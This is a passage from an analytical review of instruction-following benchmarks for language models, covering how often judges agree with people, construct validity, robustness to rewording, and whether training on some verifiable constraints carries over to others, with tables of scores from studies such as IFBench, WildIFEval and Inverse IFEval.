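|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
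| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.8-A95B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.60 | 0.58 |
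| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The ranking differs greatly between the two columns. GPT-5.5 is first on outlined documents, but when constraints apply to the whole response, it ties for sixth with GPT-5 nano, which is last on outlined documents. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, is near the top of both.

Most models do worse without an outline even though outlined tasks usually have far more constraints, so the number of constraints cannot explain the gap. When AI21 Labs compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models still scored significantly lower on whole-response tasks. The points for structure do not explain the gap either, because GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 means that it met about 96% of the other constraints even if it got all of those points.

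A more plausible reason is that a rule is harder to follow throughout a whole document. A limit on how often a word appears, or a requirement to write in capitals, applies to every paragraph, list and table. Contradictory constraints may also contribute, because the software that generates the tasks does not check whether a task's constraints conflict.

Constraint density affects weaker models most. On short outlined documents, GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 with the fewest constraints and 0.93 with the most, while GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Even when the number of constraints in a section stayed the same, each step up in the number elsewhere in the document lowered that section's score by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. This helps explain why GPT-5 nano did better on the whole-response tasks, which have few constraints in total.

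### How often judges agree with people

Five of these benchmarks come with a test of the judge's verdicts against those of people:

| Benchmark | Judge | What the judge decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | GPT-4 | The answer to each question | 89% |
| FollowBench | GPT-4 | Whether a response met all constraints | 88% |
| ComplexBench | GPT-4 with programs | The answer to each question | 87.8% |
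| AdvancedIF | o3-mini | Whether a response met each criterion | F1 of 0.723 |
| LIFT-Bench | Gemma 4 31B | Whether a text met each constraint | F1 of 0.73 |

FollowBench's human experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, slightly less often than the language model judge agreed with their majority verdict.

The F1 score for a verdict, such as "not met", combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of real cases it finds. It is not a percentage of agreement. *LIFT* averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge cannot do well just by giving the more common verdict. In its sample of 305 texts, people decided that 227 met the constraint and 78 did not. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 254 texts, or 83%, but always giving "met" would have matched on 74%.

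Nearly all of the judge's errors were too lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 bad texts but rejected only six of the 227 good ones. The checking programs covered earlier mostly made the opposite error, rejecting acceptable responses. The judge was even more lenient when given the full prompt and the whole document instead of one section, accepting 292 of the 305 texts. If the judge is also this lenient on tasks without an outline, models' true scores on those tasks are lower than the table shows.

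### How judge errors affect comparisons between models

A lenient judge makes models look more alike. If a model truly meets a share *p* of the constraints, and the judge accepts a share *a* of good texts and *b* of bad ones, the share it passes is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = b + (a-b)\,p$$

In LIFT-Bench's sample, the judge passed about 97% of the constraints that were met (*a*) and 58% of those that were not (*b*). At these rates, two models that truly met 80% and 90% of the judged constraints would appear to meet about 89% and 93%, so the ten-point gap would shrink to four. The 95% confidence intervals for models' whole-response averages are already about ±3 or ±4 points. The effect on the total score is smaller because programs check many of the constraints. The error rates could also differ across the full benchmark, since AI21 Labs chose the sample partly according to an earlier judge's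 verdicts.

More prompts would make the four-point gap easier to detect but would not correct its size. If the judge makes the same kinds of errors for every model, a large enough test should still rank the models correctly. The ranking may be wrong if the judge favors one model's style, as AlpacaEval's judge favored long answers.

Errors matter more when a judge has to decide which of two responses is better, a task that IF-RewardBench tests directly. GPT-4 answered 89% of InFoBench's questions correctly, but its grades matched the experts' on which response won, or whether they tied, for only 59% of pairs. Two responses to the same prompt often differ on only a question or two, so one wrong answer can turn a tie into a win or a win into a tie. GPT-4's grades did this in 38% of pairs and put the wrong response ahead in only 3%. On ComplexBench, agreement with people was 87.8% for questions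 but 61.4% for pairs, although people compared the pairs on overall quality.

All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies judge errors, because one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole prompt. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that responses met, a perfect model would pass about 68% of rubrics with 19 criteria (0.98¹⁹). The top seven models on ComplexConstraints scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, a range of about five prompts out of 75, so a few errors could change their order.

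## Which abilities an instruction-following score reflects

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability in the test's name. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Instruction following is also a construct. A checker establishes only that a response has 412 words or contains no commas, so reading the score as evidence that a model follows instructions requires an inference from many such facts.

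The inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that the test's constraints resemble those that users set. The second is that a model misses a constraint because it did not follow the instruction, not because it lacked another skill the constraint required. The third is that responses that meet their constraints also do the main task.

### How test constraints compare with real ones

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from constraints that real users typed into Chatbot Arena. They took the first message of each conversation and removed messages that were toxic, about code or not in English. A language model then rated how clearly each remaining message was a request with constraints, and they kept the top 10%. GPT-4o split these requests into separate constraints. The final dataset has 7,523 requests with 24,731 different constraints, or about three per request.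 One user, for example, asked for a 100-word summary of computer science for a high school student, which constrains both length and style.

Real users' most common constraints concern content, such as what to include, leave out or emphasize, whereas IFEval and IFBench mostly test length, layout and the handling of words. Some of IFBench's odder constraints may be more realistic than they look, though, since users also asked for pig latin and strict iambic pentameter.

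Largely the same models come out ahead even with a different mix. Lior and colleagues tested 14 models and compared the ranking with IFEval's using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. Tau was above 0.82, so at least 91% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

However, WildIFEval's ranking of the 14 models agreed about as closely with the rankings from MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, as with IFEval's. The models had between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, and larger models do better on almost any test. The correlation with IFEval is therefore weak evidence that the two benchmarks share an ability that MMLU does not measure. Comparing models with similar general ability would be more informative.

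Constraints in real requests also combine differently. In FollowBench, each added constraint made the others harder for GPT-4 to meet. In WildIFEval, models met about the same share of constraints however many a request contained, perhaps because people choose constraints that fit together. Even so, strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of requests.

### How far scores survive rewording

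Users also phrase the same constraint in many ways, so a score should not depend on the benchmark's wording. Dong and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Some reword the prompt, some add an unrelated constraint that does not count toward the score, and some change the constraint itself, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten variants. Under this rule, GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9 to about 78, and the score of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell by 61.8%.

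Any model that sometimes fails will score lower when it has to pass all ten variants than when it has to pass just one, so these drops don't necessarily show sensitivity to wording. If GPT-5 passed each variant 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is lower than its actual result.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. When "at most 600 words" became "at most 610 words", Qwen3-8B failed many prompts that it had passed before. Any response that meets the lower limit also meets the higher one, so the failures can't come from a stricter requirement.

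Rewording prompts changes average scores less than results on single prompts. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) rewrote IFEval's prompts to put the task and the constraints in separate sections, and the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 78.3 to 77.5. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) used GPT-4o to paraphrase 200 IFEval prompts three ways each. A reasoning model did notably worse on the paraphrases, but after it was merged with an instruction-tuned model, its score on them was 1.01 times its score on the originals. An IFEval average can therefore be fairly stable under rewording, at least for some models, but the result for any one prompt is still hard to predict.

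### Inability and noncompliance

Suppose a user asks for a script of exactly 300 words and the model writes 287. The checker returns "false" whether the model ignored the number or aimed for 300 and missed.

Lior and colleagues found that the majority of the constraints most of their models failed concerned length, especially an exact number of words, syllables or characters. Language models produce tokens, which don't always match whole words or letters, and a model that answers without drafting can't go back and trim. A person who had to write exactly 300 words in one pass, without counting, would usually miss too, because of limited ability rather than disobedience. Other real constraints depend on knowledge, such as knowledge of the spells in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

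Scores for separate types of constraint help to tell skill from compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues published such scores for the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, before and after they trained it on constraints:

| Type of constraint | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable format | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Upper or lower case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
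| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Count | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |

Before the training, the same model met 94% of one type of constraint and 7% of another. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the constraints require, because a general tendency to ignore constraints would lower all of these scores. The rise from 7% to 48% on word constraints is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model a new skill or made it use one it already had.

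Another approach is to give a model instructions that require only skills it already has. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small models instructions that conflicted with a familiar task, then compared their answers with the task's original correct answers. A model that gives the usual correct answer when told to do something else can clearly do the task, so its failure was in not following the instruction.

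### Meeting the constraint and doing the task

A request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word repeats shows how a constraint can conflict with the main task. A response can satisfy both: "Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer, dust using cocoa, chill overnight." All 17 words are different, and a cook who has made tiramisu before could use it. But it gives no quantities, and the rule would allow the word "grams" only once. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models write a normal recipe and break the rule, while others, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, tend to put the constraint first. IFBench would give higher rankings to the models that prioritize the constraint. Training on constraints can strengthen this tendency, sometimes until models abandon the task.

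In programming, unit tests can measure exactly whether a program works, and a checker can measure exactly whether it follows a rule about how it should be written. For example, if a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a "for" loop, a recursive function can pass every unit test and still break the instruction.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 checkable instructions of this kind, based mainly on the rules of Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for style and common mistakes. One sets a maximum line length, and another limits the number of branches in each function. They added five instructions to each of about 2,200 problems from two established coding benchmarks and tested 31 models. Claude 4 Opus did best on the everyday programming tasks, obeying all five instructions in 46.8% of cases when the instructions were given together with the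 problem.

Programs worked less often when instructions were added, even though the instructions did not change what the programs had to do. On everyday tasks, the average share of working programs fell by 5.8% of its original value when all five instructions came with the problem, and by 9.3% when they arrived one at a time after the model had written a first version. However, 3 to 4.5 percentage points more of the programs met every instruction when the instructions arrived one at a time. The trade-off can be avoided, since Claude 4 Opus wrote slightly more working programs with five instructions in the prompt than with none.

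### Whether users prefer models that comply

Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with people's votes on coding answers at LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena. More than 800,000 votes determine a rating for each model. They combined the two scores in a single formula,

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{Func}$$

where IF measures compliance with one added instruction, Func is the share of working programs on the original problems, and α is the weight on compliance. They then looked for the α at which the combined score best matched the ratings. On everyday programming tasks, the match was closest at α = 0.4 for ordinary correlation and α = 0.7 for rank correlation. Compliance alone matched the ranking of models better than correctness alone, by more than 0.1. On contest problems, correctness alone did better.

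This is some of the most direct evidence that a checker-based score tracks something users value. But a weight of 0.7 depends partly on how widely models differ on each score, so it does not show that users care more about compliance than correctness. Some of the combined score's advantage is also automatic, because a blend with an adjustable weight can never fit worse than its best component. And LMArena's voters judged answers to their own prompts, which may not have contained any rules like these. The score may track their preferences only because models that obey style rules write tidier code.

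### Overriding trained habits

A model can also meet a constraint that it would have met without the instruction. If its blog posts are usually about 600 words long, it will pass a test for "at least 400 words" whether or not the prompt mentions length. Instructions that conflict with a model's default behavior are a stricter test.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives models instructions that reverse the conventions human-written training examples tend to follow, such as clear formatting, commented code and correct answers. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without a list or separate paragraphs. Another poses ten easy questions, such as what a baby dog is called, and requires the model to get exactly five right. Judge models score the answers. Their agreement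 with human experts rose from 88% to 98% after Zhang and colleagues improved the judges' instructions and chose the most accurate judge for each question type.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%. Most models ranked differently than they did on IFEval, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct fell from 5th to 15th. The table shows English scores for six models on four of the eight types.

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Unusual formatting | Flawed questions |
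|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus Thinking | 67.2 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 47.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 85.0 | 32.6 | 71.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 17.8 |

Overriding habits also seems to involve more than one ability. All six models can leave comments out of code, but their scores on deliberately giving wrong answers differ by up to 90 points. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons step by step is much better than the other version at giving wrong answers deliberately and using unusual formatting, but much worse at handling flawed questions.

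The flawed questions arguably test a different ability, noticing a mistake without being told to look for one. One question describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for their total over 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out the mistake instead of following the question's format too closely and picking the nearest option.

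Zhang and colleagues compare their instructions, for which they claim no practical value, to the puzzles in IQ tests, which people seldom meet in daily life but which can still measure a general ability. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but confidence in IQ tests rests on decades of data relating scores to results at school and work, whereas a ranking that differs from IFEval's shows only that the two benchmarks measure different things.

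### Following an instruction against a pattern

A conversation, like habits from training, can pull a model away from its instructions. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user tell a model to answer every question with "USA". The user then asked ordinary factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and Camassa and Shiller wrote the model's reply to each one as "EU". After one to 50 of these exchanges, the user asked a new question and the model answered on its own, either following the instruction with "USA" or the pattern with "EU".

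They tested 13 models. Some instructions required a fixed phrase, as in this example, and others required a way of answering, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Way of answering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
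| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Answering "USA" takes no skill, so inability can't explain these failures, and repetition explains more. In a follow-up with three models, Camassa and Shiller had the models label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces the same few words repeatedly. The results resembled those for fixed phrases. When the responses were varied sentences about an unrelated topic, the models followed the instruction at least as well as on the translation and style tasks. Models seem especially prone to copying a long run of identical replies, but most real conversations don't contain one.

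Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions when the phrase agreed with its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, but only 6% when the phrase said the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B showed almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increased compliance in the two models tested with and without it. It raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, although the model sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

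IFBench scores did not significantly predict which models would stick to a fixed phrase. The correlation between IFBench scores and sticking to a way of answering was 0.55 (*p* = 0.052). With only 13 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

What a model should do after 50 exchanges is also debatable. The user has kept asking questions without objecting to "EU", and a human assistant might reasonably conclude that the original instruction had lapsed. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model a rule that redefines a word, followed by a single sentence that uses the word, and finds that the model's reading of the rule depends on how the rule relates to the sentence. Some apparent disobedience may therefore be a different interpretation of what the user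 wants.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

Sometimes following a user's instruction won't achieve what the user wants. For example, a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off the cupcakes might ask how to thicken it, but the actual cause is that the cupcakes are still warm. If the baker also asks for exactly three bullet points, a response with three tips for thicker frosting passes a check on the number of bullet points but doesn't solve the problem.

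*XYBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2026, tests whether models detect such mistakes. Its 8,115 questions include 1,741 from the forums Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, 102 that researchers selected by hand, and 6,272 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from WikiHow guides. Each question has a stated request and an underlying goal that an expert could infer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judges whether a response offers solutions to both the request and the goal, which of the two it mainly addresses, and whether it steers the user away from the mistaken approach.

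Ai2 tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared their responses with people's answers. On the Stack Overflow questions, 59% to 71% of the models' responses mentioned a solution to the underlying goal, close to the 67% for the top human answers. However, the underlying goal was the main focus of only 35% to 41% of the models' responses, compared with 55% of the top human answers.

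The comparison favors people, because Ai2 used the highest-scoring human answers to work out the underlying goal. Emphasis is also the hardest thing to judge, and two human reviewers agreed with the judge on it only 74% to 80% of the time. The true gap between the top human answers and GPT-5 may therefore be smaller than the measured 14 points. Still, the models often offered the right solution and then spent most of the response on the wrong one.

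XYBench tests instruction following in the broad sense and IFEval in the narrow one. The two can conflict, because a model that became more literal might gain points on a constraint test like IFEval and lose points on XYBench.

### Analyzing a benchmark question by question

All this evidence suggests that a single score mixes several abilities, as do LIFT-Bench's rankings, which changed when constraints applied to a whole response. Item response theory offers a way to separate them. Psychologists developed it to analyze exams, and a version with two abilities can take this form:

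$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's strengths in the two abilities, *d* is the difficulty of the question, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much the question depends on each ability. As before, σ turns the total into a probability. With results from enough models on enough questions, software can estimate all of these values without any information about what each question was supposed to test.

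Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, applied this method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two abilities, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and some questions depended on a different one than expected. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually group with safety benchmarks, depended much more on reasoning than on safety. For example, a model can fail a BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi because it lost track of who was who. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, the questions about copyrighted lyrics depended much less on safety than the other questions did.

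Six of the 16 benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety, so the results do not show what IFEval or IFBench measures. The same analysis would work well on them. If success on IFBench's word and sentence constraints rose mainly with models' reasoning ability, while success on its simpler format constraints did not, the overall score would partly measure reasoning. The breakdown for Tülu 3 suggests something similar, but one model's results can't show whether a constraint is just harder or needs a different ability.

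### Reading the score narrowly

A defender of IFEval could accept most of these criticisms. Zhou and colleagues wanted an exact result, and IFEval gives one. A score of 90% means that a model met IFEval's types of constraint, in its prompts, 90% of the time. That is true regardless of whether users write similar prompts, what caused the failures, or how good the recipes were.

For some purposes, a developer only needs to know whether the response followed the instruction. If an app expects a response in JSON, a standard format for structured data, a friendly opening sentence can break the app. It doesn't matter to the developer whether the model lost track of the format, misinterpreted it or could not produce it. Length limits matter in the same way for captions and text messages, and WildIFEval's users set them too. A judge model's rating of the whole response would be a poor substitute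 for checking these requirements directly.

For a developer who needs a model to follow a particular type of constraint, the score for that type is more useful than an overall score. Before its extra training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 81.1 on IFEval overall, but it met 94% of the constraints on format and missed nearly a third of those on length. It was therefore more reliable for fixed formats than its overall score suggests, and less reliable for responses of a set length.

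## Whether training on some constraints teaches others

Pyatkin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that most models trained on constraints such as word limits and required keywords had not become better at following other instructions. IFEval and IFBench set the same kind of task and score it in the same way, and differ mainly in which constraints they use. Yet models that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. The paper concludes that these models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types and had not learned the general skill of meeting constraints.

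Developers could have trained on IFEval's constraint types, which have been public since 2023. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes making training examples by combining synthetic requests with those types. But the argument also depends on the two tests being about equally hard, because a harder test lowers scores whatever a model was trained on.

### Difficulty or familiarity

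Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging constraints rather than trying to match IFEval's difficulty. One constraint is to use only words whose length is a prime number, and another is to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. These could be harder for a model than "at least 400 words" even if it had never been trained on IFEval.

Scores from when each test was new suggest that IFBench's greater difficulty explains much of the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. GPT-4 satisfied 77% of IFEval's prompts in 2023, while GPT-4.1, a stronger model, satisfied fewer than half of IFBench's when that test came out. The scores differ by at least 27 points, though neither model could have been trained on the prompts it was tested on. GPT-4 had probably seen similar constraints, because users asked for word limits and bullet points long before IFEval existed, but learning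 from ordinary requests isn't overfitting to a benchmark.

The same IFBench constraints also tend to be hard for different models. When Xu and colleagues ranked the constraint categories by pass rate for each of 14 models, the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.86. For every model, sentence constraints were among the three hardest categories and ratio constraints were among the two easiest. This suggests that training data doesn't explain most of the scores, because if it did, models from different developers should do poorly on different categories. Format constraints are an exception, with pass rates ranging from about 32% for GPT-OSS 120B to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

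Some evidence suggests that familiarity with the prompts also raises scores. Li and colleagues had a language model change one constraint at a time in existing prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied 71.2% of the original IFEval prompts but only 50.0% to 58.8% of four sets of variants. In one set, the change loosened the constraint, so every response that was valid before remained valid, but the score was still at least 12 points lower. Unless the rewritten prompts were harder in some other way, or their checkers made more mistakes, the model benefited from having seen prompts like the originals.

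Ai2 (2026) reported in May that IFBench scores also cluster by model family. Two Grok models led with scores above 80%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broad index of ability. Differences in what developers train for would explain this better than the difficulty of the test, which is the same for every model.

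A formula shows why comparing scores on the two tests can't settle how much each factor contributes. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, put prompts built from IFEval's and IFBench's constraints on a single difficulty scale. They used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which a model of ability θ passes a prompt of difficulty β with probability σ(θ − β). Familiarity would add a bonus *f* for types of constraint that the model had trained on:

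$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta + f)$$

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 80.6% on IFEval and 22.5% on IFBench, a gap of about 2.66 units on this scale. If every model has trained on IFEval's constraint types and none has trained on IFBench's, we can't tell from the data how much of the gap arises because IFEval is easier and how much because the models are familiar with its constraint types.

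Separating the effects of difficulty and familiarity requires models trained on different constraints. A developer could train one copy of a model on IFEval's constraint types and another on IFBench's, then give both copies both tests. IFEval's lower difficulty would help both copies, so if each copy did better than the other on the test whose constraint types it had trained on, the advantage would have to come from familiarity.

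Another approach is to write new test items of known difficulty. *VeRA* (2026) did this for mathematics by generating problems that require the same computation as existing ones but with new inputs. Average accuracy across 16 models fell by 14 points on rewritten problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by about half as much on those from AIME 2025, which had circulated for less time. A less widely used set of comparable difficulty showed no such drop, so the new inputs probably did not make the problems harder.

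### Training on IFEval's types and 29 new ones

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote IFTrain to test whether training on some types of constraint helps models follow others. It contains 29 constraint types meant to be separate from those in both benchmarks. They give models practice in basic operations such as copying, counting and formatting. One requires square brackets around every word, for example, and another requires three paragraphs with a fixed number of sentences and a fixed number of words in each sentence.

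Each training prompt combined a request from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data with one or more constraints from IFTrain or IFEval. A list of conflicts kept contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training used GRPO, with 16 responses sampled for each prompt.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
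| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | n/a | 88.2 | n/a | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | n/a | 87.8 | n/a | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | n/a | 70.4 | n/a | 46.6 |

The base models have no scores from before the training because they had no chat format. The three instruction-tuned models gained 15 to 28 points on IFBench, so training on some constraints helped with others. These gains were larger than those on IFEval, but IFBench left far more room to improve. Tülu 3's failure rate fell by 59% on IFEval, which tests the constraint types it was trained on, and by 26% on IFBench.

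How much this says about unseen constraints depends on how new IFBench's types really were. The published lists contain some close relatives:

| In training (IFTrain) | In the test (IFBench) |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in the *n*-th sentence as its *m*-th word | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
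| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
| Use no word more than once | Use no word more than *N* times |
| Start and end the response with the same word | Start and end each paragraph with the same word |

Tülu 3's largest gain was on IFBench's word constraints, from 7% to 48%, and nearly half of the 13 types in that category have a similar constraint in the training set, IFTrain. Most of IFBench's 58 types do not, including the ones about prime numbers and syllables. Scores for each type before and after training would show whether the model also improved on types with no similar constraint in IFTrain, but the paper gives only category averages.

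### Transfer within IFEval's types

Several of the experiments tested how well a model handles new versions of a constraint it was trained on. Most constraints contain a number or another value, and Pyatkin and colleagues varied the range of values used in training. When the training and test ranges did not overlap (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing), IFEval scores were consistently lower than when the two ranges were the same. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

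The result suggests that models partly learn the particular values used in training, and that varying those values helps. It may also reflect how easy the training was, since many responses are already shorter than 20 sentences and a 30-sentence limit gives a model little practice at stopping early.

In another experiment, they left one category of IFEval's constraints out of training. IFEval accuracy fell most when they left out the length or keyword constraints. It barely changed, staying at about 90%, when they left out the constraints on letter case or format. This is weak evidence that the other categories taught the model about case and format. Tülu 3 already met nearly all of the format constraints before this training, so it had little left to learn about them, and a modest loss on case constraints alone would hardly change the overall average.

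They also trained models on all 29 IFTrain types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, as expected when a model practises the types it is tested on. IFBench scores depended much less on the number of IFEval types in training. Once a model has practised IFTrain's types, adding IFEval's seems to help little on IFBench.

### Choices that changed scores on unseen constraints

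Putting several constraints in each training prompt improved results on both tests. Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, although neither test has more than three per prompt. This may be because the reward adds up the results of several checks, so each response provides more feedback.

The advantage of GRPO over DPO mostly concerned constraints the model had practised. For this comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checkers for both methods and started from two stages of Tülu 3:

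| Starting point | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After DPO | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, where a point is three prompts. The preference data may have held DPO back. It came from five other models, which seldom met every constraint in a difficult prompt. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% answered prompts with one constraint and only 2% answered prompts with five.

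GRPO's 30.6 on IFBench is also well below the 44.6 that the same starting model reached in the main results. The table uses strict scoring, but that usually lowers IFBench scores by a few points, not 14, so the amount of transfer seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

The base models' higher IFBench scores are harder to attribute to a single choice. Llama 3.1's base model reached 54.1 after training, while Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of it, reached 44.6. Tülu 3 scored higher on IFEval. The base models used a prompt format that made them reason before answering, and they had room for 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. Reasoning lets a model draft and count, which many IFBench constraints require, so the advantage could come from reasoning rather than from starting with a base model.

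Training on conversations, in which the model has to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a constraint, carried over less well. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Training data | IFEval, single-turn | IFBench, single-turn | IFEval, multi-turn | IFBench, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Both | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

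Multi-turn training improved multi-turn scores on the IFEval constraints used in training, but not on IFBench's constraints. It also raised the single-turn IFBench score by only three points. Training on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn data gave the best IFBench scores in both settings, which again suggests that varied training data helps.

### Later experiments with verifiable constraints

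Other groups have since reproduced the rise on IFBench with the same training data. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each Qwen3 model with and without reasoning. The average IFBench score across these five setups rose from 27.0 to 44.9.

*Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used only prompts with three to five constraints. Under loose scoring, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 23.1 to 41.1 on IFBench and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 30.5 to 42.4. The model improved reliably on constraints it already met fairly often, but hardly at all on some that it rarely met.

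GRPO can't learn a constraint from a group with no successes, and if a model meets a constraint 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 responses will contain a success (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Zhang and colleagues therefore identified the types of training constraint that the model met less than half the time and collected about 900 of its successful responses to them, adding a reminder to the prompt when necessary. They fine-tuned the model on these responses before starting reinforcement learning. This raised the final IFBench scores to 43.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 48.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they also gave larger rewards for rarely met constraints, the scores reached 50.1 and 52.6. Learning the harder training constraints therefore seems to help models follow the constraints in IFBench.

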